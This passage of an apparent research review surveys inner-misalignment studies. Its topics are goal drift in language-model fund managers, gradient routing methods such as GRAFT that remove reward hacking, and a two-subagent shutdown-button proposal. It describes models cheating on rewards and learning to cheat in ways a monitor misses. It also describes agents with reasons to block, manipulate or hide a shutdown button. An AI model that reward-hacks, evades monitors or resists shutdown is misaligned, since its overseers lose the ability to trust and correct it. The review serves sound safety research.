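Elo scores, like those used to rate chess players, were fitted to three-quarters of the pairs and correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. The agents' preferences were therefore fairly consistent, although nothing in training had required them to choose consistently between unfamiliar objects. The percentage measures how well some of an agent's choices predict its others, not how well its training history predicts them.

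For those predictions, Brown and Young developed a method called latent policy gradients. Instead of modelling millions of network parameters, it tracks a few hidden values, or latents, and simulates how training would change them. In a simplified version, every colour and shape has its own value, and an object is worth the sum of its colour and shape. Training on an object raises both values equally until the object reaches a target, V:

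w′ = w + φ (V − φ·w) / |φ|²

w is the list of feature values before training, and w′ is the list afterwards. The list φ has a 1 for each feature of the training object and a 0 for every other feature, so φ·w is the object's value before training and |φ|² is two, the number of features it has.

Suppose V is 4 and every feature starts at 0. The table shows the values after different training histories.

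| Trained on | Red | Cross | Ring | Red cross | Red ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Red ring | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

When training on the red ring begins in the last row, the ring is already worth 2 because it is red. Training only has to add another 2, which it divides between "red" and "ring". Nothing reduces the value of "cross", so the agent ends up preferring the red cross, its old goal, to the red ring, its current one. By the formula for choices, it would pick the cross about 73% of the time.

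The real agents showed the same patterns. They still valued features of their first goal after training on a second. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents came to value that feature more, and the new feature less than they would have otherwise. Reversing the order of training could then change an agent's final preferences considerably.

The full method also allows some features to gain value faster than others and training on one feature to change the value of another. It uses 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents, each of which has 4.8 million parameters. It predicted preferences better than the simpler versions that Brown and Young tried, including one that considered only the agent's latest goal. It also worked for agents trained in two stages when they had fitted it only to agents trained in one stage. A version that ignored the order of training did almost as well, so order explains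 only a small part of the differences between agents overall, though it matters a lot in some cases.

Shape generally influenced these agents more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect and black the weakest. Langosco and colleagues found the opposite in another maze experiment. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 runs, excluding runs in which the red line was in the way. Both teams used convolutional networks, which are designed for images, so even with this type of network an engineer can't assume that shape will influence an agent more than colour.

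Brown and Young used one network design, one learning algorithm and one kind of maze, and trained each agent only once. Their method also gives every object a fixed value, so it could represent an agent that likes shields more than apples, but not one that wants shields only when monsters are nearby. This makes it more useful for predicting what a subagent has learned to pursue than when a switch will select it. For example, the results suggest that engineers who move the warehouse robot's charging dock and retrain its charging subagent should check whether the subagent still prefers places that look like the old dock.

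### Language models that have to change goals

Language-model agents can receive goals as written instructions, so researchers can specify exactly when one goal should replace another. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had models manage a simulated investment fund and measured goal drift, meaning departures from the goal in their instructions.

Arike and colleagues instructed the model to maximise profit until its firm had $5 billion under management, and then to minimise carbon emissions, including by selling its high-emission stocks. They did not tell the model when to switch, so it had to keep checking the firm's assets with a tool. They arranged for the firm to reach the threshold after between 2 and 64 steps, whatever the model did, and measured the model's behaviour over the next ten steps. Each step represented three months of trading.

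Two scores measure drift by comparing the model with a run in which it had only the emissions goal from the start. Drift through action is the drop in the share of the available budget that the model invests in low-emission stocks. If that share is 80% in the comparison run and 60% in the test, the score is 0.2. Drift through inaction is the extra share of the final portfolio that remains in high-emission stocks. A model that buys only low-emission stocks after the change can therefore still drift if it keeps the high-emission stocks it already held.

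Arike and colleagues tested four models from 2024, and all of them drifted more after a longer profit phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted through action in 240 runs, and drifted only slightly through inaction after 64 steps, when its record of the job exceeded 80,000 tokens. Drift through inaction was generally larger than drift through action. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost only the right stocks after the change, but it kept more of the wrong ones when the profit phase had been longer.

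The models did much better in a separate test where they only had to keep one goal and received news articles and emails meant to make them abandon it. A strongly worded instruction to ignore every other goal nearly eliminated drift in that test, but the same style of instruction was not enough when the models had to change goals. Changing goals requires a model to stop imitating its own earlier behaviour, which it does not have to do when keeping one goal.

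To test whether distance from the original instructions caused the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. The models drifted much less in nearly every case, so distance was not the main cause. In another test, they kept the messages the models had received but replaced the models' replies with meaningless text. Drift increased with the number of these replies, as it would if the models were copying the pattern of the conversation. Most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive.

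*Inherited Goal Drift* reports a follow-up that used newer models, mostly from 2025, and reversed the order of the two goals. After 32 steps of minimising emissions, most models returned to maximising profit with little drift, but Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were notable exceptions. The drift score for a fully invested portfolio is the share in the wrong stocks, so a model that keeps 30% of its money in them scores 0.3. Unlike the earlier action score, this score can return to zero if the model corrects itself.

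In a harder version, GPT-4o mini managed the fund through the 32-step phase and the first ten steps after the change. A newer model then took over and could see the whole record. Only GPT-5.1 consistently eliminated the drift within ten steps. Most of the others identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but failed to sell the environmental stocks that GPT-4o mini had bought.

In that failure, the models identified the right goal and adopted it for new decisions, but they did not undo the results of pursuing the old one. Describing this as choosing the wrong goal would therefore be misleading. A switching agent could fail in the same way if each subagent dealt only with its own new work. For example, the delivery subagent might take control at the right moment but leave the robot plugged into the charger.

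Another test in *Inherited Goal Drift* came closer to showing a switch that fails to change over. After 15 steps of maximising profit, the researchers edited the model's original instructions to make the goal minimising emissions. They left the rest of the record unchanged and sent no message about the edit. The GPT and Gemini models adopted the new goal immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt it, though the version of Sonnet that reasons at length before acting usually succeeded. Models almost always followed one goal or the other completely. This pattern is consistent with a switch, but a single planner reading one line of instructions would behave the same way.

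The results also depended on the task. In a simulated emergency department, the instructions required models to prioritise patients by insurance status, while messages and patient deaths pushed them to prioritise by medical need. All the models recognised when the goal changed, and most recovered fully after taking over from GPT-4o mini, though Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash did not. It is unclear why the models did better on this task, since it was simpler and some of its tests were also shorter.

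These experiments tested goals given to models in a prompt, not goals learned in training. A model that keeps buying profitable stocks may be copying the conversation without having acquired a lasting goal of making profit. The results are therefore evidence about how reliably one model can switch between instructed goals, and only indirect evidence about inner misalignment. Newer models have also since replaced the ones tested.

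*Push Your Agent* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents know when a goal is complete. Coding agents had to collect a set number of distinct, valid items from software repositories, and an external program checked the count. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, and Codex CLI, running GPT-5.4, completed many tasks that required 50 items. With 100 items, they succeeded in only three of nine attempts in each condition. The agents had just one goal, so the experiment did not test switching. But if a system waits for one subagent to finish before switching to another, a subagent that declares success too early would trigger the switch too soon.

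### Routing by difficulty and routing by goal

A product built on language models can also make this choice outside the model. It can use a router, which is a program, often itself a model, that reads a request and decides which model or subagent should handle it. Or a main agent can keep control of the job and delegate parts of it to subagents with their own instructions and tools. In both arrangements, an engineer can observe the switch directly, unlike any switch inside the game-playing networks.

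Some routers choose a model by the difficulty of the question. They might send a simple question to a cheap, fast model and a hard one to a slower, more capable model. Both models are supposed to answer the same question, so a routing error usually wastes money or produces a worse answer. In the terms used for reinforcement-learning agents, a worse answer is a capability failure.

Other routers choose by goal. Suppose a shop has one subagent that cancels orders and another that changes them, and a customer writes, "I ordered the red one by mistake and need the blue one." If the router picks the cancellation subagent, that subagent may cancel the order without error, even though the customer asked for a change. The faulty switch caused the same kind of failure in the warehouse robot.

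Routing requests by difficulty can also change which priorities the system acts on, if its models have learned different ones. If the model used for easy questions is less careful about privacy than the one used for hard questions, a question that looks easy could receive less privacy protection as well as less computing power. An engineer would have to compare the models' behaviour on the same requests to detect this.

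High overall accuracy can hide a router's errors on less common goals. If 90% of the shop's requests are changes and 10% are cancellations, a router that sends everything to the change subagent is right 90% of the time but wrong about every cancellation. If a faulty product then raises cancellations to half of all requests, the router's accuracy falls to 50%, although neither the router nor the subagents have changed.

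None of the language-model experiments above measures wrong-goal routing. In the investment and emergency-department tests, the same model decided which goal applied and acted on it, and Cai and colleagues' agents had only one goal. To measure this error, researchers would need requests with known goals, a record of which subagent the router chose for each request, and a check on whether that subagent did its own job well. They could then send the misrouted requests to the right subagents and count how many of the failures disappeared.

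## Can each goal be confined to a part that can be switched off?

Using a method called gradient routing, researchers can sometimes confine a behaviour to a chosen part of a network and then remove it by switching that part off, but they have done this with whole goals only in a small grid world. An engineer picks the part before training begins and directs one kind of learning into it, whereas Mini and colleagues had to search the finished maze-solver network for the parts that tracked the cheese. Newer versions have removed a tendency to cheat, and knowledge of particular subjects, from language models.

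### Choosing which part learns

In ordinary gradient descent, every example can change every parameter that contributed to the output. Gradient routing adds a mask, a set of numbers that scales the changes. If θₖ stands for the parameters of part k, L(z) for the error on example z, and η for the size of each training step, the simplest version of the update is

θₖ ← θₖ − η mₖ(z) ∂L(z)/∂θₖ

where mₖ(z) is 1 if part k should learn from the example and 0 if it should not. Ordinary training is the case where every mask is 1. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, who introduced the method in *Gradient Routing*, allow a mask on any connection in the network and with any weight, though they mostly use 0 and 1.

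The mask affects only learning. All parts of the network still contribute to its output on each example, including the parts that learn nothing from that example.

To apply this to the warehouse robot, an engineer would give the network one part for charging and one for delivery before training. The engineer would then label some training runs by where the robot ended up. A run labelled "dock" would update only the charging part, a run labelled "hatch" would update only the delivery part, and an unlabelled run would update both. After training, the engineer could ablate the charging part by setting its output to zero. If the routing had worked, the robot would then only make deliveries.

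The labels aren't part of the reward, so the robot gains nothing by behaving differently when someone is labeling its runs. The engineer also makes the decision once, before the robot starts work, whereas a component that vetoes actions has to judge each one.

### Diamonds and ghosts

Cloud and colleagues tested the idea on a 5 × 5 grid containing a diamond and a ghost in random positions. The agent moved one square at a time, and an episode ended when it reached either object or after 32 steps. The agent was meant to go to the diamond, but the training signal identified the object it reached only if that object was marked. Otherwise, the signal showed only that the agent had reached one of the two. Each object was marked with probability p at the start of each episode. With p at 5%, neither object is marked in 0.95², or about 90%, of grids.

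The agent could also see the markers, which makes the problem hard to solve with rewards. One obvious scheme gives −1 for reaching a ghost that can be identified during training and +1 for any other finish. Suppose an unmarked ghost is two steps away and the diamond is five. With a discount factor of 0.97, the discounted reward is 0.97 for the ghost and 0.97⁴, or 0.89, for the diamond, so the agent does better by going to the ghost. If the ghost is marked, its discounted reward is −0.97 and the agent does better by going to the diamond. Agents trained this way avoided marked ghosts and went to unmarked ones whenever the ghost was closer than the diamond.

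For the gradient-routed agent, the researchers set a reward of 1 for reaching either square, ghosts included, and used the labels only to decide what would learn. The agent's learned gate blended a diamond expert and a ghost expert, giving the diamond expert a weight Γ between 0 and 1 in each state s:

blend(s) = Γ(s) E_diamond(s) + (1 − Γ(s)) E_ghost(s)

The table shows which parts learned from each kind of episode.

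| How the episode ended | Reward | Which expert learned | How the gate learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the diamond, type visible | 1 | Diamond expert | Towards the diamond expert |
| At the ghost, type visible | 1 | Ghost expert | Towards the ghost expert |
| At either, type hidden | 1 | Both | By the ordinary update |
| At neither | 0 | Both | By the ordinary update |

After training, the researchers fixed Γ at 1 in every state, which removed the ghost expert. They scored the remaining agent on the true aim, with 1 for a diamond, −1 for a ghost and a discount for delay. Even when p was 1%, the diamond expert outperformed both the reward scheme above and a method that discarded every unlabelled episode. At 5%, it matched what those methods achieved with six times as much labelling.

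Below 40% labelling, discarding unlabelled episodes never produced the best behaviour, however long training lasted. The remaining episodes are not a random sample, because the agent's choice of destination helps determine which episodes have a label. The alternatives improved at high labelling rates, but much of that improvement came from the test grids having more markers at those rates, not from better behaviour where markers were missing.

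The ablated agent walked into any ghost on the shortest path to the diamond, which ended the episode. The diamond expert had not learned to avoid ghosts because nothing in its training penalised them. At 10% labelling, the ablated agent finished about 0.2 points below an agent trained on a random tenth of episodes with every destination visible, although that agent needed three to four times as much training to reach the same level early on.

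Both the routing and the learned gate were necessary for the experts to specialise reliably and stay specialised. When the gate was fixed at one half, the experts began to specialise, but on average they lost their specialisms as training continued. With a learned gate but no routing, they did not specialise reliably.

This is the clearest case of researchers confining a goal to a removable part, but the architecture made it easy. Each expert received the whole grid and had its own layers for planning a route, and the two shared only the final layer. Removing the ghost expert therefore removed a means of finding ghosts as well as any tendency to approach them. We can infer little from this result about an agent that stores two goals but uses the same route-planning layers for both. Most studies of ordinarily trained networks suggest that engineers will find this second kind of agent.

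The labels also recorded destinations rather than goals, so gradient routing does little to prevent the agent from learning proxies, which is one of the four ways inner misalignment can enter such an agent. Fixing the gate removes the risk of a faulty switch only by stopping the agent from switching.

### Why a few labels can be enough

The diamond expert mostly did not learn to seek ghosts, even though training on unlabelled episodes updated both experts. Cloud and colleagues attribute this to an effect they call absorption. Labelled examples build useful features in the chosen part of the network. Those features then help the network with similar unlabelled examples, which leaves less error for the other parts to learn from.

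Suppose, as an invented example, that an unwanted behaviour needs a total strength of 10 from the removable part and the rest of the network together, and that training on labelled examples has brought the removable part's contribution to 8. On an unlabelled example, both contribute, and the remaining error is 2. If they share the correction equally, each gains 1, so removing the part leaves the behaviour with a strength of 1. If the engineer had discarded the labelled examples, the rest of the network would have learned the full 10 from the unlabelled ones.

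Absorption requires the removable part to be active when the network processes an unlabelled example. DEMix, an earlier design, gives each kind of text its own expert and runs only one expert per layer at a time. An unlabelled example passes through the general expert alone, so in the invented case the error stays at 10 and the general expert learns everything. An all-or-nothing switch in a reinforcement-learning agent would have the same drawback. To benefit from absorption, an engineer needs to let subagents act together during training, even if only one will act afterwards.

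The best comparison comes from a 28-million-parameter language model trained to write children's stories. Cloud and colleagues wanted it to perform badly on stories that mention trees or forests, which made up a fifth of the training data. They added extra neurons, routed the labelled stories to them, deleted the neurons after training, and then trained the model very briefly on other stories. When only some of the tree stories were labelled, this removed more of the ability than training a new model from scratch without the labelled stories. The DEMix design succeeded only when every tree story was labelled. However, routing also made the model worse at other stories, and this effect grew with the amount of text routed.

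Another test, in a larger model, suggests that absorption can spread to related words. The researchers routed a single word, "California", to one number in the network's internal state. After training, the words most closely tied to that number included Oregon, Colorado, Texas and Sacramento, none of which they had routed. Changing the number steered the model towards writing about California and other states. The results of these experiments match what absorption predicts, but the researchers measured where abilities ended up, not how they got there.

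### Removing a tendency to cheat

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designer did not intend. A common response is to have a monitor read the model's attempts and subtract reward when it detects cheating, but this penalty can teach the model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called GRAFT, which uses the monitor to decide where in the model learning happens and leaves the reward unchanged. The main experiment used Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, compared with about 273,000 in the diamond-and-ghost agent.

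GRAFT freezes the original model and adds two adapters, which are small sets of new neurons in every layer. The retain adapter is meant to hold the wanted behaviour and the forget adapter the unwanted behaviour. In Qwen3-8B, the two together added about 0.7% to the number of parameters. If U stands for the attempts that the monitor did not flag, F for those it did, and A for attempts at a separate set of tasks, then up to a common scaling factor the adapters learn from these gradients:

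retain adapter: ∇L(U) + 0 × ∇L(F) + ∇L(A)

forget adapter: ∇L(U) + 2 × ∇L(F)

The 2 makes up for the 0, which stops half of the new parameters from learning from a flagged attempt. Without the doubling, the model would learn flagged cheating more slowly than unflagged cheating, so the monitor would still act as a mild penalty.

The separate tasks, called anchor tasks, were programming problems that offered no opportunity to cheat. The model attempted them with the forget adapter disabled, to train the retain adapter to work without it. The researchers removed the forget adapter after training.

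The model had to solve a number puzzle by combining given integers arithmetically to reach a target, but a flaw in the scoring let it earn full reward without solving it. The monitor detected only one kind of cheating. Ward and colleagues first primed the model with examples so that it would cheat occasionally, then compared several ways of continuing its training.

| Model | Share of attempts that cheated |
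|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 4.7% |
| Trained with no intervention | Most |
| Trained with a penalty for flagged cheating | About 26% |
| GRAFT without routing, forget adapter removed | About 22% |
| GRAFT, both adapters active | Up to 38% |
| GRAFT, forget adapter removed | 1.6% |

The penalty eliminated the kind of cheating that the monitor could detect, but the model began cheating in another way. A developer relying on that monitor could have concluded that the model was honest. With GRAFT, the model cheated often during training, but training gave it no incentive to hide this, and the other kinds of cheating never became established.

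The model kept what it had learned about the puzzles after the forget adapter was removed. On puzzles modified to make cheating impossible, its solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before reinforcement learning, though an appendix lists average task performance of 79.2% and 60.2%, which would make the gap 19 points. A control model without routing did equally well on the puzzles but still cheated on about 22% of attempts, so adding spare neurons and then deleting them is not enough to stop the cheating.

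The result holds for deliberately difficult conditions. The researchers selected tasks and monitors for which a penalty was known to fail, and they did not measure how often penalties fail in practice. When only half of the puzzles allowed cheating, a simpler method called inoculation prompting did about as well as GRAFT. In this method, the developer invites the model to cheat during training and drops the invitation afterwards.

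### Does the forget adapter contain a goal?

Ward and colleagues also tested the puzzle-trained model on two other sets of programming tasks. With both adapters active, it cheated on 39.6% of attempts in one set and 8.7% in the other, compared with 11.5% and 1.4% for the original model. Removing the forget adapter lowered the rates to 9.9% and 1.2%. In the set with more cheating, the model mostly used a method that the number puzzles had not allowed. The adapter evidently contained something more general than one trick, which would be consistent with an aim such as getting the reward by any available means.

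Further tests make that reading less likely. Ward and colleagues changed the format of the tasks in five ways that made them less like the puzzles. In four of the five, the model with both adapters cheated at rates within about 2 points of the original model's. A standing goal of getting reward should survive a change of format, so the cheating looks more like a habit tied to a familiar setting, although the model might have had the goal and failed to recognise the opportunity to cheat.

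In both sets of programming tasks, the rates after removal are close to those of the original model, because the researchers froze that model, which left in place any tendency to cheat that it already had. The forget adapter can collect only what the model learns while GRAFT is running, so an engineer who suspects that a goal formed earlier in training cannot use this method to extract it.

The method has also worked on recorded behaviour. Ward and colleagues trained the larger Qwen3-32B to imitate records of other models doing programming work. Half of the records involved cheating, and the researchers labelled a fifth of those. When explicitly instructed to cheat, the trained model cheated on none of 99 new tasks. The untrained model cheated on roughly 30%, as did a model that had imitated only honest records, and the version trained without routing cheated on roughly 80%. Without the instruction,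 models trained with most of the methods cheated on fewer than about 5% of tasks, and the experiment could not clearly separate the methods. The researchers trained only one model with each method. They point out that a model that will not cheat even on request is also failing to follow an instruction, which a developer may not want.

Absorption may explain less of this than it seems to. Ward and colleagues suggest three ways in which GRAFT could keep undetected cheating out of the retain adapter:

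- Preempting exploration: a model that already earns full reward by flagged cheating has little to gain from trying anything else. This fits the number puzzles, where the other kinds of cheating did not emerge and so there was very little to absorb. It cannot explain the imitation experiment, where the records were fixed.
- Inoculation: if the forget adapter already makes the cheating likely, each undetected example produces a smaller update. In the invented case, this is the fall in the remaining error from 10 to 2.
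- Absorption in a narrower sense: the forget adapter takes more than its equal share of whatever update remains. If it took 80% of the remaining 2, the rest of the network would gain 0.4 instead of 1.

In the imitation experiment, GRAFT did better than a method that trains a forget adapter in advance and then freezes it, so inoculation by a fixed part is probably not the whole explanation. The evidence for the narrower kind of absorption is weak. In exploratory runs, gradient sizes did not differ strongly between the two adapters, although they had in earlier work on language models. The control without routing is good evidence that routing works in these settings, but researchers do not yet understand the mechanism well enough to predict where else it will work.

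### Confining knowledge

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, use gradient routing for another purpose. They want a developer to be able to give a vetted laboratory a model that knows advanced virology, and give everyone else the same model without that knowledge. Their method, GRAM, trains a language model from scratch with a large shared core and, in each layer, one small module for each sensitive subject. Text about virology always updates the virology module but updates the core only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment). General text always updates the core, and a randomly chosen module is sometimes switched on during this training so that the core learns to work with or without the modules. The developer, rather than a learned gate, decides which modules are active.

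Roland and colleagues trained an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised programming language. They measured its performance on each subject with a compute ratio. A ratio of 0.6 on virology means the model predicts virology text as well as a standard model did after 60% of its training. Removing a module lowered the ratio for its subject to about the level of a model never trained on that subject. Brief retraining on the removed subject helped little more than it helped a model that had never seen the subject.

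When only half of the training data had labels, the average ratio on removed subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering. Routing had the same advantage in the children's stories. Absorption would explain it, but the researchers have not tested this directly. Even at 0.60, the model keeps much of its ability in the removed subjects. The general pattern held in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. In a summary for Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Roland and colleagues add that the larger models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms, and that Anthropic has not applied the method to its production models.

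None of this isolates a goal. Every module in GRAM is trained to predict the next piece of text, so the virology and cybersecurity modules don't have separate goals. Removing one changes what the model can do, but not what it tries to do. If an engineer deleted the warehouse robot's map of the east wing, the robot would still try to deliver parcels there but would get lost. In new conditions, that would count as a capability failure. If the engineer instead removed the robot's goal of charging, the robot would still know where the dock is but would stop going there.

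*Gradient Routing* calls these cases capabilities and dispositions. A capability is the processing that a behaviour requires, such as recognising a red tile and finding the shortest path to it. A disposition is the additional processing that determines whether the agent takes that path. Cloud and colleagues expect capabilities to be hard to separate during training, because defending a computer system and breaking into one take many of the same skills. But they expect that once a capability has been removed, a developer can safely train the rest of the network further. Dispositions may be easier to separate, since the defender and the intruder use those skills differently, but further training could bring the unwanted disposition back.

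GRAM's results therefore concern a different problem from the one a misaligned subagent presents. GRAFT comes closer, because its model was almost certainly still able to cheat after the forget adapter was removed. A direct test would give an agent two destinations it can reach equally well, then check whether removing a part changes which one it chooses without making it less efficient at reaching either.

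### Overlapping abilities and sensitive settings

Routing alone can fail to separate abilities that a network would naturally learn together. Cloud and colleagues tested routing on a network that compresses images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstructs them. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of the numbers and 5 to 9 to the other. A decoder that read only the second half then reconstructed 5 to 9 with an average error of 0.08 and 0 to 4 with an error of 0.32. This separation required a strong penalty on the size of the 32 numbers. When a network was trained only on 5 to 9, without routing or the penalty, a decoder could reconstruct both groups from its codes with an error of 0.08. The digits share strokes and curves, so a network can learn to encode some of them by training only on the others.

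In the warehouse robot, navigation could likewise end up in the charging part, and switching that part off would then remove navigation too. Something similar may happen on a smaller scale in GRAFT, because every unflagged attempt updates both adapters, so useful skills can end up in the forget adapter. In the four task formats where the model hardly cheated, removing the forget adapter lowered task performance by 3 to 7 points.

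An engineer also has to choose which examples to route, how large the removable part should be and how strictly to mask the rest. Nobody has a general rule for these choices. In GRAM, letting more of the sensitive text update the core makes the model better at the sensitive subject but separates that subject less cleanly. GRAM's score on retained virology departed from the trend at 5 billion parameters, which Roland and colleagues attribute to their settings. A developer can try many settings on small models but may be able to afford only one full training run of a very large one.

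### Relying on the labels

GRAFT can work with few labels. Ward and colleagues trained a 135-million-parameter model on six simple tasks. When they reduced the share of recognisable cheating that the monitor flagged to 10%, GRAFT often still lowered the rate of cheating considerably. It always reduced cheating more than a penalty did, though it often did worse on the task itself.

Which behaviours the labels cover can matter more than how many labels there are. In one of the six tasks, swapping the kinds of cheating that the monitor could and could not recognise left the final model cheating about 60% of the time. The forget adapter can absorb undetected behaviour only if that behaviour resembles what the adapter has already learned. In the warehouse, labelling trips to a dock beside the robot might do little to help the adapter capture trips to a distant dock that depend on different landmarks.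 Roland and colleagues leave systematic labelling errors as an open question, since their experiment removed half of the labels but left the rest accurate.

GRAFT doesn't change the reward, so unwanted behaviour can also crowd out wanted behaviour. In a harder version of a simple number-sorting task, the model tried to cheat on every list, which left the retain adapter no honest attempts to learn from. A penalty worked slightly better there because it made some honest attempts worthwhile.

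### Whether the rest still works

Removing a part also leaves the rest of the network to handle situations it had little training in. Suppose the gate gave the diamond expert a weight of 0.02 near ghosts. The diamond expert would have received about a fiftieth of the usual gradient there, yet after the removal it would have to choose every move. It still worked in the grid world, but Cloud and colleagues warn that this does not hold in general.

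In one language model with 700 million parameters, the researchers routed 20 words related to virology to a small region and then deleted that region. The deletion raised the model's error by 1.69 on biology text and by 1.94 on general text, so it damaged general ability more than its target. After brief retraining on general text and then on two biology samples, the error was still 0.03 above its original level on general text and 0.18 above it on biology text. The larger remaining error on biology is weaker evidence of lasting removal than it seems, because the general text used for retraining was far more plentiful and varied than the two biology samples. Retraining after removing a goal is also riskier, because it may change what the agent pursues.

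GRAM and GRAFT reduce the problem by training the network partly in the form it will have after the removal. In the number puzzles, GRAFT did about as well without this training. In the six simple tasks, omitting it reduced performance to near zero in two and below that of the untrained model in a third. The warehouse robot would likewise need to practise deliveries with its charging part switched off, while someone kept its battery charged. A robot that has permanently lost its charging goal will always need that help, so ablation can remedy an unwanted goal but not a conflict between two goals that the robot needs.

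## Can some components check or overrule the others?

Designers have proposed several ways for some components to check or overrule others. Most depend on some component already having the right goal or rules. Nobody has shown that any of these methods works in a highly capable agent. The evidence is mainly informal arguments and invented cases, plus early tests of one design in a small simulated world.

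### Two subagents with a veto

*A Shutdown Problem Proposal* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) addresses how to design an agent that works normally until someone presses a shutdown button, and then stops. Most goals give an agent a reason to prevent the press. For example, a delivery robot can't deliver parcels while it is off. If the designer rewards the agent for shutting down, it may press the button itself. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI-safety group, had previously struggled to design an agent that obeys the button, doesn't manipulate it, and builds any further agents to behave the same way.

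Wentworth and Lorell simplify the problem to two actions, with the button either pressed or left alone in between. The agent contains a work subagent, with utility function u_work, and a shutdown subagent, with utility function u_stop. Either subagent can veto an action, and the agent then takes a fixed default action, such as doing nothing. People operate the button, and the design is meant to stop both subagents from influencing it.

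The two subagents make opposite assumptions about the button:

Work subagent: maximise E[ u_work | do(button = unpressed), observations ]

Shutdown subagent: maximise E[ u_stop | do(button = pressed), observations ]

The do(…) notation, which comes from the study of causation, means setting the button's state from outside and cutting its links to everything that would normally affect it. Each subagent therefore plans as if the button will end up in one particular state, whatever the agent or anyone else does.

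Suppose the warehouse robot will deliver ten parcels if it keeps working and none if it stops. It could give up one delivery to stack crates in front of the button, which would lower the chance of a press from 50% to 10%.

| Plan | Ordinary agent's expected deliveries | Work subagent's expected deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button clear | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 10 |
| Stack crates in front of it | 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 | 9 |

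The ordinary agent stacks the crates, but the work subagent leaves the button clear. It assumes the button will not be pressed, so it sees no benefit in preventing a press. The shutdown subagent has no reason to cause a press because it assumes one is certain.

Wentworth and Lorell argue that the subagents would then bet all their influence on whether the button is pressed. The work subagent would promise to obey the shutdown subagent if the button is pressed, since it expects never to have to keep the promise, and the shutdown subagent would make the opposite promise. Once the button's state is known, one subagent has full control. Until then, the vetoes rule out any action that either subagent considers worse than the default. For example, if the work subagent proposed building a second robot that ignored shutdown buttons, the shutdown subagent would presumably veto it.

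### Why the assumption has to be causal

If the subagents used ordinary conditional probabilities instead, they could still have a reason to manipulate the button. A robot that considered only the cases where the button stays unpressed might wire the button to press itself whenever the robot drops a parcel, because it would then never drop one in the cases it considers. MIRI had encountered this problem, and a commenter asked whether the new proposal had it too. Wentworth replied that it didn't, because do(…) makes each subagent ignore any mechanism that could cause a press.

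Another commenter gave an example with three equally likely scenarios. The button is pressed in the first and not in the second, and both subagents score 0 in each. In the third, the agent wins a lottery and gains control of the button, which is worth 6 to the work subagent and −6 to the shutdown subagent. The table compares two plans for the third scenario.

| Plan if the agent controls the button | Work, given unpressed | Shutdown, given pressed | Work, do(unpressed) | Shutdown, do(pressed) |
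|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press it | 0 | −3 | 2 | −2 |
| Leave it unpressed | 3 | 0 | 2 | −2 |

With ordinary conditional probabilities, both subagents prefer to leave the button unpressed, because doing so adds a good scenario to the work subagent's average and removes a bad one from the shutdown subagent's. With do(…), each average includes all three scenarios under either plan, so neither subagent gains from manipulating the button. The commenter accepted this answer but raised other objections.

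Wentworth and Lorell are less confident about this part of the argument than about the rest. They think that making bets with outsiders who predict presses in the normal way might still give the agent a reason to influence the button.

### What the vetoes leave unprotected

The agent has no reason to keep the button within people's reach. If stacking crates in front of the button saved time, the work subagent would gain an extra delivery, and the shutdown subagent would not object, because it expects a press anyway. Wentworth confirmed in the comments that the shutdown subagent would not veto removing the button. According to the post, the agent also wouldn't particularly care if its actions killed the operators as a side effect.

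The agent might even want to keep people away. Both subagents have bet influence on the button's state, so both want an accurate reading of it. The commenter with the lottery example suggested that the safest place for the button would be a vault full of sensors, with nobody around to cut a wire or block the camera. Wentworth, in the same thread, argued from this desire for accuracy that the agent would preserve the signal from the button. Both points can be true, but a perfect signal is useless if nobody can reach the button. I consider this the most serious objection to the design. A designer could directly reward the agent for keeping the button accessible, but would then have to specify what counts as access.

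The causal assumption can also lead the agent to bad decisions. In the comments on *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, one reader pointed out that the agent would bet on the button being independent of the person pressing it. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if the supervisor reaches for the button and it stays unpressed, or if she stays away and it is pressed anyway. If she has a 50% chance of reaching for it, each subagent values the ticket at 50 cents. Both would agree to buy it for 40 cents, although it will never pay out.

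One suggested repair is to add a third subagent that has realistic beliefs about the button and tries only to make money from the agent's internal bets. Its proposer did not know whether this would bring back the incentive to interfere. Another reply was that the agent need not hold false beliefs, because do(…) can be part of how it plans. This doesn't solve the ticket problem, since the agent buys tickets according to its plans.

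Vetoes could also block useful work. A commenter described an investment that scores −1 at first and 10 at every later step, while the default scores 0 throughout. A shutdown subagent that used the same scores would expect the agent to stop before any benefit arrived, so it would compare −1 with 0 and veto the investment. Wentworth replied that u_stop need not be related to those scores. This is a fair answer, but the designer must still write a u_stop under which the subagent would tolerate the losses involved in ordinary work.

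The shutdown subagent must also prefer some available action to the default. If the default is to do nothing and the subagent is content with that, it will veto every other action. One commenter suggested adding a separate do-nothing action that gives the shutdown subagent an extra unit of reward, so that it has something to bargain for. Another thought that choosing a default was probably as hard as the original problem.

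Wentworth and Lorell want the work subagent to have most of the bargaining power, so that the agent spends most of its effort on work. But if each subagent has a veto, each can threaten to block everything unless it gets an equal share. The proposal assumes the subagents can make binding contracts. If they can't, they might attack each other to escape the vetoes, or one might become capable enough to outwit the other. The post lists subagents "breaking out" of the negotiation as an unsolved problem.

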